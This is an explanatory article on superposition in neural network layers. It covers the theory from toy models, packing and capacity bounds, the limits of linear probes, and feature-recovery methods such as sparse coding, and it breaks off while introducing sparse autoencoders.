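# Superposition across neural network architectures and the methods for recovering overlaid features

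## What is superposition?

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. It stores them as overlapping directions, and a suitable calculation can still recover their values. Superposition matters in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, because it prevents researchers from listing what a layer represents by examining its neurons one at a time. Researchers worked out the theory in small feedforward models and have done most of the follow-up work in language models. Networks for images, graphs and time series have received less attention.

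### Features as directions

A neural network transforms its input in layers. For each input position, graph node or time step, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The length of this list is the layer's width, so a layer of width 512 that processes text represents each word as a point in a 512-dimensional space. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it: that a text is in French, or that a picture contains a dog. The tidiest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. A looser one gives each feature a direction in the activation space, which need not run along any neuron's axis. The activation vector h is then a weighted sum,

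h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i (zero if the feature is absent) and wᵢ is its feature direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues for it on the grounds that most of the arithmetic in a network consists of linear maps, which makes directions the natural format for storing information. The hypothesis only requires the step from feature values to activation vector to be linear. Computing those values from the input can be highly nonlinear, as it is when a network works out from the words whether a text is sarcastic.

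*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. The strong form looks doubtful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. Claims about superposition need the weak form to hold only for the features under discussion.

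### The definition

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If a layer has directions for more than m features, some of them must overlap, meaning that their inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is not zero. This overlap causes interference when measuring a feature. If w₁ has length 1, measuring feature 1 by taking the inner product of h with w₁ gives f₁ plus an unwanted contribution fⱼ⟨w₁, wⱼ⟩ from every other active feature.

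Any set of directions can overlap, so a useful definition of superposition must also require that the features can be recovered. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) puts two conditions on a set of features. The interference condition requires each feature's direction to have a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. The recoverability condition requires a single readout, meaning any map from the activation vector to estimates of the feature values, to recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for some stated tolerance ε. R² is one minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the feature's variance, so it equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout that does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

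Recoverability depends on the inputs as well as the geometry. Shi and colleagues consider three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another. If only one feature is active, with a positive value, it contributes minus half that value to the measurements of the other two. A readout that replaces negative numbers with zero then recovers all three exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so when all three features are active at equal strength, the activation vector is the same as when none is, and no readout can tell the two cases apart. Whether these directions meet the definition therefore depends on how often such inputs occur.

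The definition is slightly too broad. Two features at 60° in a plane satisfy both conditions, even though the plane has room for both at right angles. Superposition usually refers to the stronger and more interesting claim that there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

### Why a polysemantic neuron is not proof

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition would explain such neurons, but a polysemantic neuron is not necessarily a sign of superposition.

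Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons each represent one feature, the feature directions are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now outputs 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second outputs 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so each looks polysemantic when examined alone. But the two directions are still orthogonal, and adding the outputs and multiplying by 0.71 recovers f₁ without any f₂. The features don't interfere, so there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that a code in which every neuron helps represent every input need not have more features than dimensions.

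Architecture affects how likely such a rotation is. When a layer applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, the neuron axes form a privileged basis, meaning that features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. The axes of a word embedding, the table of vectors that represent words, are arbitrary, so it makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate is polysemantic, though superposition can still occur.

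Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models wide enough to give every feature its own direction. In these models, random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity then kept them there. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a reason to look for superposition, but confirming it or ruling it out requires evidence about the feature directions.

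### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one number. Shi and colleagues take two independent on/off features, f₁ and f₂, each active with probability p, and store them as h = f₁ − f₂. The features' directions are +1 and −1, which overlap as much as two directions can. One possible readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The best linear readout instead estimates f₁ as p + h/2. With p = 0.05, the two readouts give the following estimates of f₁.

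| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| only feature 1 | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| only feature 2 | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features fire, which happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

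R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

That is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, so sharing works better when the features are rarer. Rarity does not improve the linear readout. The other feature contributes half the variance of h at any p, so R² stays at exactly 0.5.

Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in linear superposition if some linear readout recovers it to the stated tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout can. The two features on the number line are in non-linear superposition for any tolerance below one half, provided p is small enough.

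The figure of 0.5 is one case of a general limit. For N uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that linear readouts reach an average R² of at most m/N. Linear superposition of many more features than dimensions therefore requires correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress passages of Wikipedia text, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Words that tend to appear together received overlapping directions. The presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", and because the two often occur together, this interference makes the estimate more accurate on average.

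### What a failed linear probe shows

The standard tool for finding a concept in a network is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activation vectors to predict a label. If the probe fails, the network may or may not represent the concept.

The number-line example is a reason for caution, but its ceiling of 0.5 applies only to a linear readout that estimates the feature's value and is scored by R². A classifier only has to decide whether the feature is on, and the rule "feature 1 is on if h is above ½" makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU readout. R² also penalizes small errors heavily when a feature is rare. If a feature is on in one input in a thousand, a readout that is off by just 0.1 on every input scores far below zero, yet thresholding it at ½ would classify every input correctly.

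A small change to the code makes the classifier fail as well. Let h = f₁ + 2f₂. The four combinations of the two features give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Feature 1 is on at 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2, so no single threshold on h separates on from off. h still determines both features exactly, and a following layer could extract f₁ with three ReLU neurons, as ReLU(h) − 2ReLU(h − 1) + 2ReLU(h − 2).

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the gap persists in large layers. Suppose at most k of N features are active at once. Nonlinear methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, can recover every such combination from a layer whose width is of order k·log(N/k). A linear readout needs a width that grows almost with the square of k to handle every combination. For on/off features, this is true even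 if the readout can apply a threshold. At widths between these two, a layer can hold features that linear classifiers cannot all detect reliably.

This is a worst-case result, and typical inputs are easier. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that with randomly drawn feature directions, a width proportional to k·log N is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on any given set of active features. Without noise, and with 20 features active out of a million, the formula gives a width of about 3,060 for all estimates to be within 0.5 of the true values 99% of the time. Linear probes may therefore work well in practice even in a crowded layer. But if a probe fails, the feature may still be present in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

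### Where the idea came from

Sparse coding, which describes each data point as a combination of a few elements from a large set, is older than its use on neural networks. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field applied it to the visual cortex, using more elements than input dimensions and elements that were not at right angles to each other. Arora, Li and colleagues applied it to word embeddings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act, with larger weights for more common senses. To test this, they fused random pairs of words into single ambiguous words and retrained the embedding. With a thousand such pairs, the vectors from one standard method had an average cosine similarity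 of 0.91 to the predicted sums. They then used sparse coding to find about 2,000 recurring directions in a 300-dimensional space, with at most five used for each word. Elhage and colleagues cite this work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of. They themselves trained small networks on artificial features, so that they knew what the features were and could watch the overlap form.

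### Reading, identifying, using

Researchers who report finding a feature in a network may mean different things. Shi and colleagues describe six levels of claim. For evidence from trained networks, the most important distinctions among them are whether a feature can be read, whether its direction has been identified, and whether the network uses it.

A feature can be read if some readout recovers its value from the activation vector. This is the recoverability condition again. A successful probe supports it but doesn't establish the direction along which the network adds the feature. Garg and colleagues point out that this direction can differ from the one along which a probe best reads the feature. Suppose a network adds "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A probe that responds to "cat" and ignores "happy" has to point along (1, −1), at 45° to the direction of "cat". In high dimensions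 the two directions can be almost at right angles. When they differ, editing the activation vector along the probe's direction to change the feature will change other features too.

Reading a feature, or even knowing its direction, also does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which a linear readout of a suitably wide, random, untrained layer can detect, for every pair of on/off inputs, whether both are on, provided few inputs are active at once. A probe would therefore detect all of these conjunctions in a network that has learned nothing. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the feature's value inside the network, and must then measure the effect on the output.

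Researchers can test these claims directly in a toy model because they choose its features. The features of a trained network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of candidate directions from the activation vectors. A candidate direction may be easy to name even if the network never uses it.

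## Why do networks learn to overlay features?

Overlapping directions can store extra features, but this does not explain why training would produce the overlap. Most of the explanation comes from a toy model by Elhage and colleagues, which is small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. In that model, overlap lowers the average error once features are sparse enough.

### The toy model

Each input is a list of N artificial feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active in a fraction p = 1 − S of inputs.

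A linear layer of width m, smaller than N, compresses each list into an activation vector h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. The readout takes the inner product of h with each feature direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU. Written out, the estimate of feature i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. The readout is "tied", meaning it uses the same directions as the compression. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the average of Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − estimateᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the squared error on feature i.

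Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the top two, like the linear version. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two perpendicular pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

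### Dropping a feature or tolerating interference

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, while keeping it adds interference to the other features. In a linear network, this interference always increases the loss more than representing the extra feature reduces it. A ReLU changes this tradeoff because it removes negative interference from the estimate of any feature that is off. This helps most when only one feature is active, and as features become sparser, nearly all inputs with any active features have only one.

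The code h = f₁ − f₂ from the previous section shows how importance enters. Give feature 1 an importance of 1 and feature 2 an importance I of at most 1. Storing only feature 1, and always guessing zero for feature 2, has an average cost of I·p. Storing both gives wrong estimates only when both are active, at a cost of (1 + I)p². Sharing is cheaper when

p < I/(1 + I).

For equally important features, the threshold is one half, as Shi and colleagues also find. If feature 2 is a tenth as important, it has to be active on fewer than about 9% of inputs. A readout that used the dropped feature's average instead of zero would shift these thresholds somewhat.

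Elhage and colleagues mapped the same choice by training networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the second feature's importance. The map has regions where the network drops the second feature, shares the dimension, or gives the second feature the whole dimension. The boundaries look sharp because the best arrangement switches where two loss curves cross, even though the loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with sparsity.

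Some of the boundaries are less sharp than they appear on the map. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath solved the case without biases exactly and found that the best weights sometimes change continuously. He also found that when both features are dense and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each, so that the single number represents a blend of the two features.

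*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the mapping with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 features. With more features per dimension, sharing became dominant at lower sparsity. In the first run, insufficient training made some features appear to share dimensions even with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where sharing is unnecessary. About 8% of features appeared to share at 95% sparsity, and 82% at 99%. Rare features appear in few examples, so apparent overlap among them may disappear with more training.

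### The limit on packing

There is a minimum to how much N directions of length 1 must overlap in m dimensions. The squared inner products, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least

N(N − m)/m.

Shi and colleagues prove the bound using the N × N matrix of all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. This total is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal N/m, which makes it N²/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of N leaves the bound, N²/m − N.

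For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and a regular pentagon meets it. Each direction has two neighbours at 72° (inner product 0.31) and two at 144° (−0.81). The squares of these four inner products add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5.

Arrangements with the same total overlap can have very different losses. Four directions in a plane have a total overlap of at least 4. Two opposite pairs at right angles reach that minimum, and so do directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. In the first arrangement all the overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes it when only one feature is active. In the second, three of the four overlapping pairs have positive inner products, which pass through the ReLU unless a negative bias cancels them.

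In wide layers, each overlap can be small. With 10,000 features in 512 dimensions, the typical inner product between two features can be as small as about 0.04, so an active feature changes another feature's readout by about 4% of its own value. Interference becomes serious when many features are active together.

The three directions at 120° from the previous section show this on a small scale. With each feature active on 5% of inputs, always at strength 1, and no bias, the readout gives these estimates:

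| Active features | Share of inputs | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 13.5% | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| two | 0.7% | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0.01% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the estimates are half what they should be. A more elaborate readout that assumed at most two active features could correct the estimates, but no readout can recover all three features.

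### Feature capacity and the polytopes

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature occupies. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality". When they trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at a few values, which correspond to regular shapes:

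| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional layer holds many of these shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, so a feature interferes only with other features in the same shape. Opposite pairs dominate over a wide range of sparsities.

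Scherlis and colleagues proved that features must divide into such perpendicular groups whenever their capacities add up to the full m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, classified the toy model's shapes mathematically. In their illustration, the features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while those for heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. The first three features have a capacity of 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, which adds up to the three available dimensions. They showed that the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions, reveal this grouping in whatever order the features are listed.

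Unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features arranged in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their model.

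Capacity also gives a general rule for which features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues treat m as the total capacity to divide among features. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fractional share. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this common rate all the way up to a share of 1, and none if it would reduce the loss by less even at a share of 0. Sharing requires diminishing returns to capacity. If returns increase instead, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and the others none.

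One model with a complete solution computes a weighted sum of the squares of N features, using fewer than N neurons that each square their input. Features can share neurons only if representing each one more fully brings diminishing returns. This requires the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, to exceed 3, the value for a normal distribution. For features that are usually zero and otherwise uniform around zero, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, where p is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active, so sharing can occur when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, features whose importance differs by a factor of up to 17.5 can share neurons.

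The change of task also alters the geometry. In this model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and capacity rises smoothly with importance instead of staying at one half. A large group is harder to interpret because every axis mixes many features, whereas small groups can be rotated so that each axis mixes only a few.

### Sharing in a large toy model

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active per input. In narrow layers, some features were represented by directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The represented features still outnumbered the dimensions. As the width grew, more features were represented, until all of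 them were.

As in small models, each feature therefore still changes abruptly from nearly absent to represented, while the number of represented features rises smoothly. With E features active on average, the width needed to represent all N features grows as E·log(N/E). In this experiment, that width is about 265 times a constant of order one. As the layer widens, the loss falls only slowly until it reaches that width, then falls in proportion to 1/m. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs a wider layer to represent every feature.

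### Correlated features

The features so far have occurred independently, but real ones often occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on features that were always active together. If there was room, the network put them at right angles. With less room it placed them close together, and with less still it merged two features into one direction that represented only their sum, losing the difference between them. It tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

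With richer correlations, interference between features can improve the network's estimates. In word experiments by Prieto and colleagues, for example, interference from "December" improved the estimate of "Christmas". Their networks barely detected "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but estimated it with an R² above 0.5 in real passages. The surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

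Width affects which strategy a network learns. Prieto and colleagues generated twelve features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the arrangement based on correlations because this linear solution needs smaller weights. Its squared lengths total only m, the number of dimensions. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of length near 1, so their squared lengths total about N, the number of features.

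Both strategies can occur in one layer. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout. The packing bound is a poor guide to how a network arranges correlated features, because reducing their overlap can discard useful information.

A regular shape isn't proof of superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition on data in which no two numbers were correlated. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it was computing with sines and cosines. Each circle consists of two ordinary features, the sine and cosine of an angle, plotted against each other.

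### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

All of these explanations assume that the network has too few dimensions for its features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, describes neurons that become polysemantic by accident, which can happen even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

Such accidents needn't be rare. If each feature starts out closest to a random one of m neurons, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs would share one. If the two features in a pair have opposite signs and never occur together, a ReLU readout separates them perfectly, so moving them apart wouldn't lower the loss. Sharing a neuron would cause errors for features that often occurred together, and training would tend to separate them.

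These pairs can meet the formal definition of superposition, because their directions overlap and both values are recoverable, even though the layer holds fewer features than dimensions. A count of overlapping pairs therefore cannot show that a layer has too few dimensions for its features.

### Neurons and the privileged basis

The compressed layer of the basic toy model has no privileged basis. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every inner product, and therefore every output, unchanged, so training does not favor lining features up with the axes.

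Elhage and colleagues broke this symmetry by applying a ReLU to the compressed layer too, which made features line up with neurons. When the features were dense, many neurons each represented a single feature. As sparsity rose, more neurons became polysemantic. The setup is somewhat artificial because the task doesn't need the extra ReLU, and training bypasses it where possible, for instance by setting biases that keep neurons in their linear range.

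In a second task, the network has to output the absolute value of each feature, which two neurons can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were dense, but features shared neurons when they were sparse. The network could therefore compute with overlaid features as well as store them. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations seem to reflect one feature, while its weaker ones mix several, so the neuron would seem monosemantic if only the strongest were examined.

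### What should depend on the architecture?

The toy results suggest several differences between architectures. These are expectations for the evidence from trained networks to test.

Overlap should depend on how many useful features a layer has to represent relative to its width, and on how many are active at once. A wide layer trained on a narrow task might have little overlap. Elhage and colleagues also expect less overlap in mixture-of-experts networks, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each input and can therefore have more neurons for rare features.

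The position and type of the nonlinearity should matter too. In the toy model, a ReLU after the readout removes interference. If there are only linear operations between a layer and the output, nothing filters the interference, and the layer could accurately store many more features than it has dimensions only if the features were correlated. The tanh function, common in recurrent networks, can separate on/off features by saturating. But it keeps negative values, so it does not simply erase negative interference as a ReLU does, and storing features in opposite pairs may be less useful.

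Features should line up with individual neurons more often where the basis is privileged. Elhage and colleagues classify the neurons of convolutional networks and of transformer feedforward layers as having a privileged basis. Word embeddings and the residual stream (the running sum that transformer layers read from and add to) have no privileged basis. In graph networks, how a model pools its nodes into one vector may also affect the alignment.

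How a network mixes signals should affect how many features a vector has to hold at once. A convolutional layer has a separate activation vector for each image position. Early layers process small patches, which probably contain few features, while later layers combine larger areas and may have more features active per position.

Message passing, in which each node of a graph combines the vectors of its neighbours, could quickly raise the number of active features. Suppose a node adds up the vectors of ten neighbours, each with five different active features out of a possible 10,000. The sum has 50 active features, and by the E·log(N/E) rule, the width needed to represent every feature rises about sevenfold. Averaging the vectors instead would shrink each feature's value but leave the same number active.

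A recurrent network updates one activation vector at every time step. If later steps depend on earlier inputs, that vector must hold the earlier features alongside the current ones. Features from different times may then have to share directions, which is called temporal superposition. The pressure to overlap should grow with how long the network must retain information, even if each input contains only a few features.

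## How are overlaid features recovered from a trained network?

Researchers can estimate the feature directions of a trained network from its activation vectors, from labels on some of the inputs, or from the network's weights. Most recovery methods return directions, but some return a simplified copy of part of the computation.

### Directions for named concepts

A linear probe needs labelled inputs. For an on/off concept, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as σ(v·h + a), where h is the activation vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts v and a to fit the labels, which gives one readout direction v per concept. Researchers can fit more probes than the layer has dimensions, but only for concepts that someone has thought to label.

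A class-mean direction uses the same labels and requires no training. It is the average activation vector over inputs that contain the concept, minus the average over inputs that don't. If the matching feature is independent of all the others, the other features' contributions cancel and the difference points along the matching feature's direction. A probe's direction instead tilts away from features that would interfere with the reading.

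Correlated features distort the class mean. Suppose feature 2 is present in half of the inputs that contain feature 1 and in a tenth of the rest, and both features have strength 1 when present. The difference for feature 1 is then w₁ + 0.4w₂ instead of w₁. Shi and colleagues also note that class means miss any property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average. The method works best on narrow tasks whose relevant concepts researchers already know. For instance, Makelov and colleagues used it to build a reference dictionary for a task in which the language model GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name.

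### Clusters, principal components and non-negative factors

K-means clustering, an older method of data analysis, needs no labels. It assigns each activation vector to the nearest of n centres and moves the centres to minimize the total squared distance. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt note in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that this is equivalent to sparse coding with exactly one active element per input. The number of centres can exceed the layer's width, but each centre describes a whole activation vector, not a part of one. If two of 100 features are active on each input, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair would need its own centre.

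Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A space of m dimensions has at most m such components, so the method cannot find more features than dimensions. It can also fail to find any of the features. For example, if five equally frequent, independent features have directions that form a regular pentagon in a plane, the activations vary equally in every direction in that plane, so any two perpendicular axes are equally good principal components. Conventional independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, is also limited to m components.

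Non-negative matrix factorization approximates activations as sums of non-negative components with non-negative coefficients. It therefore suits layers whose outputs are non-negative, such as those that end in a ReLU. Because the components cannot cancel each other, they tend to behave like parts that add up. Users usually choose far fewer components than the layer has neurons. With as many components as neurons, the neuron axes already reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error alone gives no reason to use more.

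A sparsity penalty provides that reason. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example in which Murphy and colleagues (2012) applied non-negative sparse coding to word vectors. Murphy's group tested the result by asking people to pick the word that didn't belong in a group. Precision was 92%, compared with 46% for components from singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis.

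### Sparse coding, worked on a pentagon

In sparse coding, the set of available directions is called the dictionary, and it can contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. If the columns of D are these directions, each of length 1, the coefficients z for an activation vector h are those that minimize

‖h − Dz‖² + λΣ|zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, favours codes with few nonzero coefficients, and λ sets its weight. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but minimizing that number is computationally hard in general. With the L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary, the problem is convex, and standard algorithms can solve it.

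Suppose the dictionary is the pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart, and only feature 1 is active, with value 2, so h = 2w₁. Three ways of reading the features give these estimates:

| Readout | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inner product with each direction | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| the same, with a bias of −0.7 and a ReLU | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
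| sparse coding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain inner products are nonzero for all four inactive features because of interference. The ReLU removes the negative values and the bias removes the two small positive ones, but the bias also lowers the active feature's estimate from the correct value of 2 to 1.3.

Sparse coding compares different ways to reconstruct the same vector. A coefficient of 2 on feature 1 reconstructs h exactly, but so do coefficients of 3.24 on each of features 2 and 5, or −1.24 on each of features 3 and 4. The absolute values sum to 2, 6.47 and 2.47 respectively, so the penalty selects feature 1. The last row of the table shows the result of basis pursuit, which minimizes this sum while requiring exact reconstruction. The penalized version shrinks the coefficient by λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 it returns 1.9.

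Sparse coding fails when too many features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, then h = w₁ + w₃, which is the same point as 0.62w₂. Sparse coding reports feature 2 at 0.62, because one small coefficient has a lower sparsity penalty than two larger ones. In general, codes with k active features all produce different points only if no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels out, because two such codes can differ in up to 2k places (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*). Any three directions in a plane can cancel, so the pentagon guarantees unique recovery only when one feature is active at a time.

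Vompa describes orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that finds the sparse code by repeatedly picking the direction that best matches the unexplained part of h. Another solver, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), starts with all coefficients at zero. It then repeatedly projects the current reconstruction error onto every direction, adds a fraction of the result to the coefficients, and moves each coefficient a fixed amount towards zero. FISTA is a faster version of ISTA.

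### How wide must the layer be?

If the feature directions are suitably random, sparse optimization can recover k active features out of N with a width of order k·log(N/k), as given in the first section. A single linear map needs a width of nearly k².

The difference arises because, in the worst case, interference from k active features can all push the estimate of another feature the same way. One way to keep the total error below ε is to make each overlap smaller than ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow as (k/ε)² log N, where the log N factor accounts for the pairs that overlap most. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better, even if the readout for each feature uses a different direction from the feature itself.

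On typical inputs, interference from different features has mixed signs and partly cancels, so the total grows as √k instead of k. This is why Vompa's guarantee for any given set of active features needs a width proportional only to k·log N.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate the widths needed for a million features with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, they find that sparse optimization needs about 920 dimensions and a linear map that works for all combinations needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between the two, but including the constants could change this comparison. Vompa's formula includes them and gives about 15,300 dimensions for 100 active features, at the same tolerance as the earlier figure of 3,060 for 20 features. That width is sufficient, but a narrower layer might also work.

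Sparse solvers are also more powerful than the one-step readout in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. If a layer is too narrow for any compressed-sensing method to recover its features, the readout cannot recover them either. Lower bounds from compressed sensing therefore limit how much superposition the toy model can have.

### When the directions are unknown

These widths all assume a known dictionary. Klindt and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a trained network, where researchers have to learn the directions and the coefficients together. Sparse coding does this by alternating between finding sparse coefficients for every activation vector with the dictionary fixed, and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error with the coefficients fixed, keeping each direction at length 1.

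The activations alone don't determine the dictionary's directions, which is called the identifiability problem. If h = Wf, then h = (WM)(M⁻¹f) for any invertible matrix M, so a different set of directions with different feature values explains the activations equally well. Requiring the feature values to be sparse rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹f usually has many more nonzero entries than f.

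In the pentagon example, whether the features can be recovered depends on how they occur together in the data. If only one feature is ever active at a time, all activation vectors lie on five rays from the origin, which point in the feature directions. But if features 1 and 2 only ever occur together and at equal strength, their activations lie on a single ray along w₁ + w₂, and no method can separate them using activations alone.

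Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary, except for the order and scale of its directions. An algorithm may still fail to find the right dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the best solutions for sparse autoencoders match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

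Klindt and colleagues also draw on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) about networks trained to classify. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss represents the underlying variables up to a linear map. This would justify looking for features as directions. But the theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold in superposition.

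### Sparse autoencoders

Solving an optimization problem for every activation vector is slow when there are billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns an encoder that computes the coefficients in one pass:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = Dz + c.

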